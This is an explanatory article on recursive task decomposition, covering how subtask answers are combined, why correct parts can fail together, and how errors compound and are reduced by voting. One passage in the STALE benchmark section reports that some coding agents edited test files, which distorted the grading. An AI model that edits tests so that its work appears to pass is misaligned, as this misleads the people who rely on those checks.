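# Recombining Subtask Results: The Integration Problem in Recursive Task Decomposition

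## What is recursive task decomposition, and what does its combining step do?

Recursive task decomposition is a method for doing a task that is too large for one person or AI model to do well. The method is to split the task into smaller ones, split those again where they are still too large, give each small task to a separate worker, and combine the answers level by level into an answer to the original task. AI safety researchers proposed it in the 2010s for training and supervising AI systems on work that no single person can judge. AI agents now use it daily, for instance to write software.

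*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. The root of the task tree is the question of which design is better, and it splits into three subtasks: comparing how useful the designs are, comparing what they cost, and searching each one for risks. Comparing usefulness requires, among other things, a forecast of capacity and ridership, which in turn requires a corrected figure for how many people use transit now and an estimate of how many people each proposal could carry on the busiest routes. The cost comparison branches into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. The leaves of the tree are jobs that one worker can finish, such as finding comparable projects and looking up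 what they cost.

Each worker in the tree is a copy, meaning one instance of a person or a model working on one task. A copy's context is what it can see while it works. Answers pass up the tree. In the transit case, one copy turns the ridership and capacity figures into a forecast, the copy above it turns the forecast and neighbouring answers into a comparison of usefulness, and the copy at the root turns three comparisons into a verdict. Turning the answers to subtasks into an answer to the task above them is the combining step, and it occurs at every point of the tree except the leaves. Christiano and colleagues point out that combining at the root requires value judgments that no leaf supplies, such as how to compare different benefits and which risks to accept.

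### Decompose and Respond

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2021) reduces the method to two operations. Decompose means asking for responses to a set of simpler tasks. Respond means answering the original task, given the responses to zero or more simpler tasks. The paper also calls this second operation Compose when there is at least one such response. A leaf is then a task that a copy of the model answers without any sub-answers, and combining is ordinary answering with sub-answers as additional input. A useful subtask has to be simpler than its parent, and its answer has to help a person demonstrate or judge an answer to the parent.

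An appendix to the paper implements the two definitions as a function a few lines long. The function takes a task and a list of answered subtasks, each paired with its response. The list starts empty.

1. The function checks whether the task can be answered from what is on the list.
2. If more help is needed, it names one new subtask and calls itself on that subtask, which may lead to further splitting lower down.
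3. When the response comes back, it adds the pair to the list and returns to the first step with the original task.
4. Once the list suffices, it writes the answer.

Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives a simple example, in which a question-answering system doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The first subtask is to find out how solubility is measured, and the answer is by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. That answer goes on a list, and the next subtasks are to find out how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The three answers on the list are enough to conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble.

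The function requests one subtask at a time so that, as Wu and colleagues explain, a later subtask can depend on the result of an earlier one. In the solubility case, the first response determines how to word the other two questions. If a copy had to send all three at once, it would have to guess which measure to use, and it might receive one figure by weight and the other by volume. Working in sequence is slower because each subtask must wait for the previous one to finish. Current systems let the model decide whether to run subtasks in sequence or in parallel. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an agent delegates subtasks to new instances of itself, in sequence when later ones need earlier results and in parallel when they are independent.

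### Amplification, HCH and factored cognition

Christiano's 2016 essay starts from the difficulty of stating what a powerful AI system should do. Christiano proposed defining a transformation that improves a given system, rather than defining good behaviour directly. The transformation typically involves running the system many times and using more computation. This approach, called amplification, makes an agent more capable by letting it delegate subtasks to copies of itself.

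Ought, a nonprofit research organisation that took up the idea, explains it with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to equally able copies, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers appear at once. This single step of amplification adds up to 25 hours of work. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the second level adds 2,500 hours. If the tree grows without limit, the result is what Christiano named HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers questions by consulting copies who can do the same. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano proposed it as a precise definition of what a person would conclude with unlimited help, which real systems might approximate.

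Ought wanted to find out how much of this real people could do. It uses the term "factored cognition" for reasoning done as many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes designs in which every question has its own workspace, containing the question, the subquestions asked so far with their answers, and room for a reply. A worker sees only one workspace, for 15 minutes, and a different worker handles each subquestion. The taxonomy also favours replacing the worker who asked the subquestion. One person works on a question until they ask the first subquestion, and another takes over when the answer arrives, so that nobody gains thinking time by waiting. Any thoughts the first person didn't write down are lost, and the person who combines the answers need not be the one who decided what to ask.

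Budgets stop the tree of subquestions from growing forever. A worker decides how much of the remaining budget each subquestion may use, and only the amount used is deducted from the total. Ought's December 2018 progress update describes software in which the budget was working time. The software also limited how many characters could enter or leave a workspace, to push participants towards small units of work.

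Without pointers, caps of this kind would make it impossible to ask anything about a book, or to sort a list of a million numbers, because the question would not fit. A pointer is a reference to a large object that a worker can pass on without reading or retyping the object. For example, a worker might see only a request to multiply #1 by #2, and can open #2 to see the number or pass it on unopened. A book becomes a first sentence followed by a pointer to the rest. Ought notes that the scheme can carry out any computation with pointers and recursion together, though it remains disputed whether people working in 15-minute pieces could find the right computation for every task.

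This isolation persists in today's software. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), subagents with the same parent share no memory and have no channel between them, and each can create its own subagents down to a set depth, three by default. According to *Spine* (2026), two widely used coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, also let one agent hand work to others and collect the results. The agent that delegates and combines is usually called the lead agent there, and an agent that receives a subtask is called a subagent.

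### What the method was for

Engineers now use delegation mainly to get through long jobs, but its original purpose was supervision. Training a model requires some signal about which outputs are better, and Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where that signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. Neither method works for setting economic policy or designing a transit system, because the task is too big for anyone to judge the result, and waiting to see how the transit system turns out takes a decade. Developers could train on a stand-in such as user satisfaction, but a capable model may then learn to manipulate the users. The general problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge directly is called scalable oversight. Decomposition could help because people can judge the leaves, then use the answers at each level to help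 them judge the level above.

Christiano and colleagues used recursive decomposition in a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and the model learns to predict the answers that this team produces. At first the model's help is useless, and the person answers only easy questions. The model learns those answers, which lets the team handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The learning step, called distillation, trains one fast model to reproduce the answers of a whole task tree, so the finished model answers directly, without the tree.

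Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, likens it to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by searching ahead from its own first guesses and then learning to predict what the search would choose. AlphaGo Zero's amplifying step is a fixed, well-understood search algorithm, whereas in this scheme a person decides what to ask and how to interpret the replies. Christiano and colleagues state that their method has no outside measure of a good answer, and that the objective is implicit in how the person combines the sub-answers. A flaw in the combining therefore affects more than that one answer, because the next model learns the flawed answer as the correct one.

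Their experiments did not test this. They trained models on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the true answers, and they needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. This is good evidence that the training loop is stable when someone already knows how to split tasks and combine the results. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

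A second reason Ought wanted small steps was that training a model on deliberation requires data about deliberation, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get it was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer (2022) contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps of a task they understand how to split, with outcome-based systems, in which people supervise only final results. Process-based systems are attractive because somebody would endorse every step towards an answer. Distillation weakens this advantage somewhat. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model will generally not follow the structure of the tree, so people have endorsed how the training answers were produced, but the model may reach its own answers differently.

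Recursive task decomposition has so far been used for oversight only in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### What combining demands

Sometimes combining is trivial. Ought gives the example of 351 × 5019. The copy at the root asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. One more 5019 is left over, so the copy asks a third copy for the sum and passes on the reply:

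351 × 5019 = (300 × 5019) + (50 × 5019) + (1 × 5019) = 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669

The distributive law of arithmetic guarantees that the pieces add up to the whole, so the copy at the root can combine them without judgment or any knowledge of how the other copies worked. Most tasks have no such law, so the sub-answers must meet three requirements for the combining step to work.

The subtask results must be correct. If the first product had come back as 1,505,000, the copy at the root would have added it anyway, and it could have caught the error only by redoing some of the work it had delegated.

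Subtask results must also be compatible. One copy may rate a transit design as very useful on the assumption that trains run every five minutes, while another prices the same design with a train every ten. Each answer is sound on its own assumption, but they describe different railways. A written comparison of two transit systems produces no error message when this happens, but a program can catch a mismatch if it can define what counts as compatible. In the network puzzle of Christiano and colleagues, the hand-written program requests the first stop on the route from one point to another, checks that this stop is next to the starting point, and returns a question mark if it is not. The merge operation in *DIG to Heal* (2026), a system for teams of AI agents, likewise fails with an error message unless all the parts are finished and structurally compatible.

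Finally, the sub-answers must contain what the parent task needs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped people with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely when the task was to detect deception by an AI assistant. The sub-answers covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so no way of combining them could have recovered that information.

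Ought foresaw that a large tree might break down even if every copy does its best and makes no mistake it can see, because none of them sees the whole. The integration problem is the difficulty of combining separately produced answers into a whole that works.

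## Why can parts that each work fail when put together?

Correct answers to every subtask may not be enough to answer the original question. Suppose the task is to find the median of nine numbers, the middle one when they are sorted. Three copies get three numbers each, and each reports its group's median to the root copy. The copies send the same reports for both sets of numbers below.

| Groups | Reported medians | Median of all nine |
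|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 100), (3, 4, 101), (50, 51, 52) | 2, 4, 51 | 50 |
| (1, 2, 3), (3, 4, 5), (50, 51, 52) | 2, 4, 51 | 4 |

The copy at the root receives 2, 4 and 51 both times, so any fixed rule for combining those numbers gives the same answer both times and is wrong at least once. The median of the medians is 4, which is right for the second set only by luck. No copy made a mistake, so more careful copies at the leaves would not help, and neither would a more intelligent copy at the root.

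Sums and maxima cause no such trouble. Adding the three group totals gives the grand total, and the largest of the group maxima is the largest number overall. Group averages alone aren't enough to find the overall average, but the root can calculate it if each copy reports its total and how many numbers it had. For example, if two numbers average 10 and eight others average 20, the average of all ten is 18, not 15.

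In the database paper *Data Cube*, Gray and colleagues (1997) classified functions by how much information about each part is needed to compute the result for the whole. A function is distributive if its values for the parts are enough, as with sums and maxima. It is algebraic if a fixed-size summary of each part is enough, however large the part is, as with averages. It is holistic if no fixed-size summary is enough, as with the median or the most frequent value. They also note that these classes matter for parallel databases, where separate machines process parts of a table and a final step combines their results.

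To combine results without loss, the summary of each part must contain everything about that part that affects the overall answer. More exactly, any two inputs whose summaries all match must also have the same answer. The two sets of nine numbers break this condition. A copy can always satisfy it by passing on its entire part, but then the root has to do the full task again, so the useful question is whether short summaries can satisfy it.

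### Asking each part for the right thing

A smaller version of the original task may be the wrong subtask. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, and each worker returns the second-smallest number in its group. For the groups (1, 8, 9) and (2, 6, 7), the workers return 8 and 6, which omits the correct answer, 2. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a planning model to rewrite the instruction so that each worker returns its two smallest numbers, which is always enough to find the answer.

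No list of fixed length is enough to find the median, but the root can ask further questions. If it asks each group how many of its numbers are at most 25, the first set of nine gives 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and the second gives 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. The median is the fifth number in order, so it is above 25 in the first set and at most 25 in the second. The root can find it by repeating the question with other cut-offs. The impossibility therefore applies to one round of short reports. The root can avoid it by asking for subtasks one at a time, but it then has to wait for the answers.

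The same loss occurs when the sub-answers are judgments. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that sees which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered and another that sees which type arrived. Asked how likely it is that the order was filled correctly, each agent rightly answers 50%, whichever type it saw. Whether the order was correct can be determined by comparing the two types, but not from the two estimates.

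Chu and Shen measure what a reporting format loses by comparing two ideal predictors, one that sees only the reports and one that sees all the evidence behind them. They take the difference in expected log loss, a score that penalises a predictor for giving low probability to what happens. In the connector case, the predictor with only the reports can only give 50% and the other is certain, so the format loses one bit, which is the whole answer. On 60 test cases of matching orders to products, a formula that combined the agents' probabilities got 44 right, while a model given the underlying specifications got all 60 right. Two of the three models tested had reported their probabilities exactly, so for them the reporting format caused the whole gap.

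Probabilities are enough in other cases. When three agents each read a separate sensor on a machine, and the sensors' errors were independent, the formula recovered the correct joint probability for all 32 patterns of readings. The two cases differ because each sensor reading is informative by itself, while a connector type is informative only when compared with the other connector type.

A model can also receive all the information it needs and still answer incorrectly. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another agent the position of the entry they needed. The complete table fitted into a compact message, but the model that received it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 right when it could reason for longer.

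Xu and colleagues separate these kinds of failure with a product of three ratios. The first is the share of the best possible score that an ideal combiner could reach from perfect sub-answers. The second is the share of that score that the actual combiner keeps, and the third is the share that remains once the workers make their usual mistakes. If the ratios are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the system reaches about 65% of the best possible score. Better workers and a better combiner can raise that to 80% but no further, because the other 20% was lost in deciding what each part should report.

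In experiments with texts of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), splitting the text matched or beat a single model reading everything on five of six tasks, including summarising and answering questions. It failed on inferring a character from dialogue, where clues in different places mattered only in combination. The models date from 2024, and newer ones cope better with long texts, which weakens the case for splitting at that length. The difficulty with the character task comes from how the clues are spread across the text, so using a better model to read each piece would not remove it.

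*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups 30 tasks by how much information the agents must exchange. The easiest group includes finding a maximum and taking a vote, which one agent can do from brief reports. The hardest group includes sorting a list spread over all the agents, where any agent's output may depend on any other's data. The success rate of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three open models, fell from 62% on the easiest group to 12% on the hardest, and no team of 50 or more agents solved a task in the hardest group. Some of the drop probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks themselves, since another of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, dropped by about 15 percentage points between the same groups when one agent had all the data and nothing needed combining.

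### The stale price

Sub-answers can contain everything the parent needs and still be incompatible. This is easy to study in software, because anybody can run the combined result. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) begins with a small service that reads and writes prices in a database. Two workers change the service at the same time without seeing each other's work.

Worker A adds a cache to make reads faster. The cache keeps copies of prices the program has already looked up. A's patch, or set of code changes, works as follows.

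1. It creates an empty cache.
2. When something asks for a price, the function `get_price` checks the cache. If the price is missing, the function copies it there from the database, and then it returns the cached price.
3. When a price changes, the function `update_price` writes the new price to the database and deletes the cached copy, so that the next read fetches the new price.

Worker B adds a single function, `bulk_update`, which writes many new prices straight to the database.

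Each patch is correct alone. With only A's patch, every price change goes through `update_price`, which always clears the old copy. With only B's patch there is no cache to clear. The version control program Git merges the two without objection, because they change different lines. The merged program then does this:

| Step | Database | Cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | empty | |
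| Read the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| Read the price again | 80 | 100 | 100 (should be 80) |

The service keeps returning the old price, and no error message appears. A's patch introduced a rule that every write must clear the cached copy, and B's function breaks that rule. B had no way of knowing about the rule, and A could not apply it to a function that did not yet exist.

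*Can Pre-trained Language Models be Used to Resolve Textual and Semantic Merge Conflicts?* (2021) uses the term "semantic merge conflict" for cases where the text merges cleanly but the result does not build, fails a test it would otherwise have passed, or runs incorrectly. It reports that such conflicts happen daily in the development of Microsoft's Edge browser.

### Measuring interaction failures

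Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure these failures. They run one set of tests on the code with patch A alone, with patch B alone, and with both, and count the tests that fail on the merged code but with neither patch alone:

interaction failures = | F(A and B) − (F(A) ∪ F(B)) |

Here F is the set of tests that fail. If patch A alone fails test 4, patch B alone fails nothing, and the merged code fails tests 2, 4 and 7, the count is two (tests 2 and 7). A pair of patches is eligible only if each one passes the tests for its own task.

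The number of failing tests is a poor guide to the number of faults, because it depends on how many tests touch each fault. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a run in which one subagent passed another subagent's module an argument it didn't accept. That call made 34 tests fail until a third subagent fixed the module.

The simplest STALE experiments use four small helper functions added to Django, a web framework. While an agent writes code that calls the helpers, a script changes one to four of them by either renaming them, adding a required argument, or changing their return type. With renames and new arguments, the merged code failed on exactly as many helpers as the script had changed, in every run. Agents that saw the new helpers before writing had no failures from these two changes, but still averaged 0.13 failures per run when the return type had changed.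 Across all three kinds of change, a message of about 130 tokens describing what the script had changed cut the average number of failures per run from 2.50 to 0.04.

Xia and colleagues then applied the same changes to 12 existing Django helpers. One of them, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent, running GPT-5.5, had to write a version that first removes spaces and hyphens. Its version called the helper by its old name, but the script had renamed the helper in the meantime, so the merged program stopped with an error. Across all 12 helpers, 105 of 108 runs (97%) produced an interaction failure.

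When the agent received a message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded, including all 36 with a changed return type. When the script had added a required argument, the message sometimes led the agent to edit the helper itself, which conflicted with the script's edit to the same lines. The message was better than most messages between workers could be, because the benchmark generated it from a finished change, while agents that talk as they work can only describe plans and unfinished code.

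By contrast, interaction failures were rare on tasks taken from real changes. Xia and colleagues collected 685 pull requests to Django, which are changes that a developer submits for review before they enter the shared code. They formed 4,262 pairs that edit a common source file and kept the 417 in which the human patches merged cleanly and both tasks made sense from the same starting point. Agents solved the two tasks in each pair separately. One of the 834 runs produced an interaction failure, a single failing test. GPT-5.5 had none in 72 runs on the most closely linked pairs.

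Two grading errors made the early failure counts on these pairs much too high. Some agents had edited the test files, so the official tests did not always apply properly. The researchers had also run each patch alone on only its own task's tests, but had run the merged code on the tests for both tasks. If patch B by itself broke one of A's tests, the failure first showed up after merging and looked like an interaction. Nearly all the apparent failures vanished once the researchers discarded the agents' edits to test files and ran all the tests every time. Any claim that parts work alone therefore requires running each part on all the tests, including those for the other parts.

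### How common are they?

Neither one in 834 nor 97% is a reliable estimate of how often parallel work fails in practice. The constructed tasks guarantee a clash, because the script makes a breaking change to a helper that the agent has to use. The pull requests are biased the other way, because developers had already reviewed and accepted them, and Xia and colleagues suggest that this process had made the changes compatible. But the agents wrote new patches, so review could have helped only by shaping the tasks and tests. The selection also removed pairs with textual conflicts, about 36% of the candidates in one batch. To get a better estimate, we would need records of agents' parallel work before anyone reviews or repairs it, from more projects than Django.

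Older data on human programmers gives a rough comparison. In *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013) replayed past merges in three open-source projects with usable test suites (Git, Perl and the storage system Voldemort). Of 1,694 merges, 16% had conflicting text, 1% merged cleanly but failed to build, and 6% built but failed tests. About one in eleven textually clean merges was therefore broken. Tests failed after 4% of merges in Git and 28% in Perl. Brun and colleagues did not check that both sides passed the tests before the merge, so some of these faults may come from one side alone, the same ambiguity that inflated STALE's first counts.

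### Counting the possible interactions

The number of places where parts can clash grows much faster than the number of parts. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts give 45 pairs and 200 parts give 19,900. Even checking every pair would miss some failures because, as Xia and colleagues point out, some need three or more changes at once. Suppose three copies each write a component that uses 40% of a computer's memory. Any two would fit in memory together, but all three would need 120% of it. Checking every group of three among 200 parts would take more than 1.3 million checks.

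If most of these combinations mattered, no large program or organisation could work. Herbert Simon gave the standard explanation of why they mostly don't in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He observed that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of subsystems with strong interactions inside each one and weak interactions between them. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends only on their aggregate behaviour over long periods.

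Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days it is nearly even everywhere. Once a room has settled, one temperature reading is enough to predict how it will affect the rest of the building. A short summary of each part then contains almost everything that the whole depends on, a condition the medians did not meet.

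This structure reduces the number of interactions to consider. If 200 parts form 20 groups of 10, there are 900 pairs of parts within the groups and 190 pairs of groups. If the groups affect each other only in aggregate, there are 1,090 relationships to consider instead of the 19,900 possible pairs of parts.

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, but argued that we find them often because complex systems built from stable pieces have time to form. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and whenever the phone rings, the piece in hand falls apart. One builds stable units of ten parts and joins those into larger units. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the other watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

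Software written by agents shows some sign of this sparseness. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 577,045 pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time in the same project. Only 7.38% of the pairs changed a common file, and in a third of those the shared files were all documentation, configuration or similar. But pull requests that change different files can still conflict. In a smaller sample, 79 of 167 textual conflicts arose between such pull requests, because the branches also carried other changes. A clean merge also does not show that the combined program works, since the price cache and the bulk update could easily be in different files.

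Simon's argument applies to task trees, with two reservations. First, a weak connection in the building has a small effect, but a single call between two modules in a program can stop both, so even rare interactions can do serious damage. Second, a building already has walls, whereas somebody has to decide where to split a task. A split between closely connected parts puts strong interactions between copies that cannot see each other. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing interfaces beforehand, if they know the task well enough to tell where its parts interact weakly.

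Simon also thought it might be partly true that the world looks decomposable only because we fail to notice or understand the systems that are not. His remark about outlines applies even to well-divided tasks. An outline has room for relations between the main parts and for relations inside each part, but a detail in one part that affects a detail in another, such as the rule about clearing cached prices, has no place in it and tends to get lost.

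## How do errors build up on the way to the final answer?

Even when all the parts fit together, a task tree can fail because one of its many steps is wrong. In the simplest model, a task takes n steps, all of them must be right, and each fails independently with probability e. The probability that the whole task succeeds is then

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

If a task has 220 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 11% of the time. Cutting the error rate per step to 0.1% raises this to 80%, and reaching 90% requires an error rate of no more than about one in 2,100 steps.

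The model assumes that any single error ruins the result. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses the same formula for contaminated information and concedes that the formula overstates the damage in long contexts, where one wrong fact usually does little harm. A comparison of transit designs can still recommend the better design despite a wrong opening date, but one wrong line can invalidate a proof.

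The model also assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't when a single agent works through a long task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step never recovered after an agent's first error. A fresh copy of the agent for each step doesn't see the earlier confusion, although it may still receive a wrong result as its input. Independence can be a fair approximation when the steps are uniform and the method is known. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt included the full procedure, and accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if small random errors accumulated.

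### An early test with GPT-3

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, measured compounding errors in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. After ten worked examples, GPT-3 evaluated expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either by giving the answer directly or by simplifying the expression one step at a time.

| Levels of nesting | Step by step | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
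| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Working in steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at one level and more than ten times as accurate at three. Errors still compounded, and faster than the simple model predicts. If every level had multiplied accuracy by the same 66%, accuracy would have been 44% at two levels and 29% at three. The steps themselves got harder, because GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the expression each time. The share of malformed responses, often with unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% to 46%.

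A second test included a real combining step. Each function was defined by two calls to the previous function, such as g(x) = 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3). One prompt asked GPT-3 which calls were needed, and another supplied their values and asked for the result. Accuracy at the three depths was 22%, 5.7% and 0.9%, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and zero for direct answers. Each extra level roughly doubles the number of calls, so the simple model predicts that the success rate is roughly squared. Squaring 22% gives 4.8%, close to the measured 5.7%, and squaring 5.7% gives 0.3%, somewhat below the 0.9% measured. This arithmetic is easy for current models, but longer tasks can produce the same pattern.

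### Errors that the combining steps catch

A copy that combines answers may notice that one of them cannot be right. Suppose that a tree has n leaves and h levels of combining steps, and that each level removes a share c of the errors that reach it. The expected number of leaf errors in the final answer is then

n · e · (1 − c)^h

The combining steps add their own errors, which pass through fewer checks because they occur higher in the tree. The table shows a tree with 220 leaves in which every copy errs 1% of the time and each level catches half of the errors from below.

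| Position in the tree | Copies | Expected errors made | Levels left to pass | Expected errors in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 220 | 2.20 | 3 | 0.275 |
| First combining level | 44 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.110 |
| Second combining level | 11 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.055 |
| Root | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 |

The expected total is 0.45 errors, and if errors are independent, the final answer contains none about 64% of the time. If the combining steps caught no errors, all 276 copies would have to be right, which happens 6% of the time. Combining steps make up a fifth of the work in this tree but cause almost two-fifths of the remaining errors, so extra care helps more near the root.

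The weak point of this model is its assumption that c is constant. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes the same assumption in a theorem about a hub that checks the work of several agents and detects each error at a fixed rate. In practice, the rate depends on whether the copy combining the results can see the error. It can see that a ridership forecast exceeds the city's population, but not that a plausible product of two large numbers is slightly wrong.

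Having a central agent check the other agents' work seems to contain errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It reports, in a widely repeated pair of figures, that errors grow 17.2-fold when a system merely joins the agents' outputs together, and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinates and checks the work. These factors estimate the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, so they don't show that central checking cuts wrong answers to a quarter. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

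Experiments that plant errors give more direct evidence. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents questions that required facts from several documents, and inserted an error into either one agent's input or the input that all agents shared. Across six team structures, an error in one agent's input lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27. Some of this gap arises because more agents received the shared error, but those agents also had no correct version to compare it with. In a task tree, the root introduces a shared error of this kind when it describes the task incorrectly to every copy.

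### Voting and reliability amplification

Several copies can attempt the same step and vote on the answer. If three copies err independently with probability e, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 1% this is about 0.03%, and the chance of getting all 220 steps right rises from 11% to about 94%, but the amount of work triples.

Christiano saw early on that amplification would need something similar. If an agent consults ten copies that each have a 1% chance of giving a disastrous answer, and one such answer spoils the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. Repeating amplification pushes the failure rate towards 100%. Christiano therefore proposed alternating amplification with reliability amplification, which makes an agent fail less often, even if it also makes the agent somewhat less capable. In one version, three copies discuss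 a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

Alternating delegation and voting reduces errors only if the starting error rate is low enough. Suppose delegation multiplies the failure rate by ten and is followed by a perfect majority vote of three. A starting rate of 1% grows to 10%, and the vote brings it back to 2.8%, so the agent ends up less reliable than before. A starting rate of 0.1% grows to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. The break-even point is a starting rate of about one failure in 300.

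Voting on open-ended work is harder than this arithmetic suggests, because there may be many good answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. The copies will rarely choose the same answer, so if they cannot recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Voting is also harder over a series of decisions. Three copies may each have a different sound plan, but once the group takes the first step of one plan, the other two copies may not understand it well enough to take over if its author fails. Voting also increases the error rate on any question that most copies get wrong in the same way. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time.

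The vote count can also go wrong. John von Neumann studied this problem for computers built from unreliable parts, and Schulman restates his result in a 2003 paper. When three inputs are each wrong less than half the time, a component that takes their majority produces an output less reliable than the inputs if it errs at least one time in six. A program that counts identical answers almost never errs, but a model that has to decide whether three differently worded forecasts agree may err much more often.

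### When the copies share their errors

The 94% figure assumes that errors are independent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a simple model in which all copies share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise succeed or fail independently. However many copies vote, a step's failure rate cannot fall below ρe, where e is the error rate of a single copy. With ρ = 0.5 and a 1% error rate, a step still fails at least 0.5% of the time, and the chance of completing 220 steps is at most about 33%.

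The same limit applies to a checker. If each attempt at a step fails with probability e, and the checker catches a share q of errors and orders one retry, the step fails with probability e(1 − q) + qe². Anchan and Sen reduce q by the probability that the cause of the worker's error also affects the checker. The table applies their formulas to the 220 steps.

| Method | Failure rate per step | All 220 steps right |
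|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% | 11% |
| Checker that catches 80%, independent of the worker | 0.21% | 63% |
| Same checker, sharing half of the causes of failure | 0.60% | 26% |
| Vote of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 94% |
| Vote of three, half of the errors shared | 0.51% | 32% |
| Any number of votes, half of the errors shared | at least 0.50% | at most 33% |

### A million steps without an error

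Voting has worked very well in one case. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, chose each move. Each call saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position.

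For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a run with no voting would almost certainly fail within the first 10,000 moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a task ten times as long adds little to the number of votes needed per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the run finished without a mistake.

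The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, usually because the model's reasoning had become confused. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

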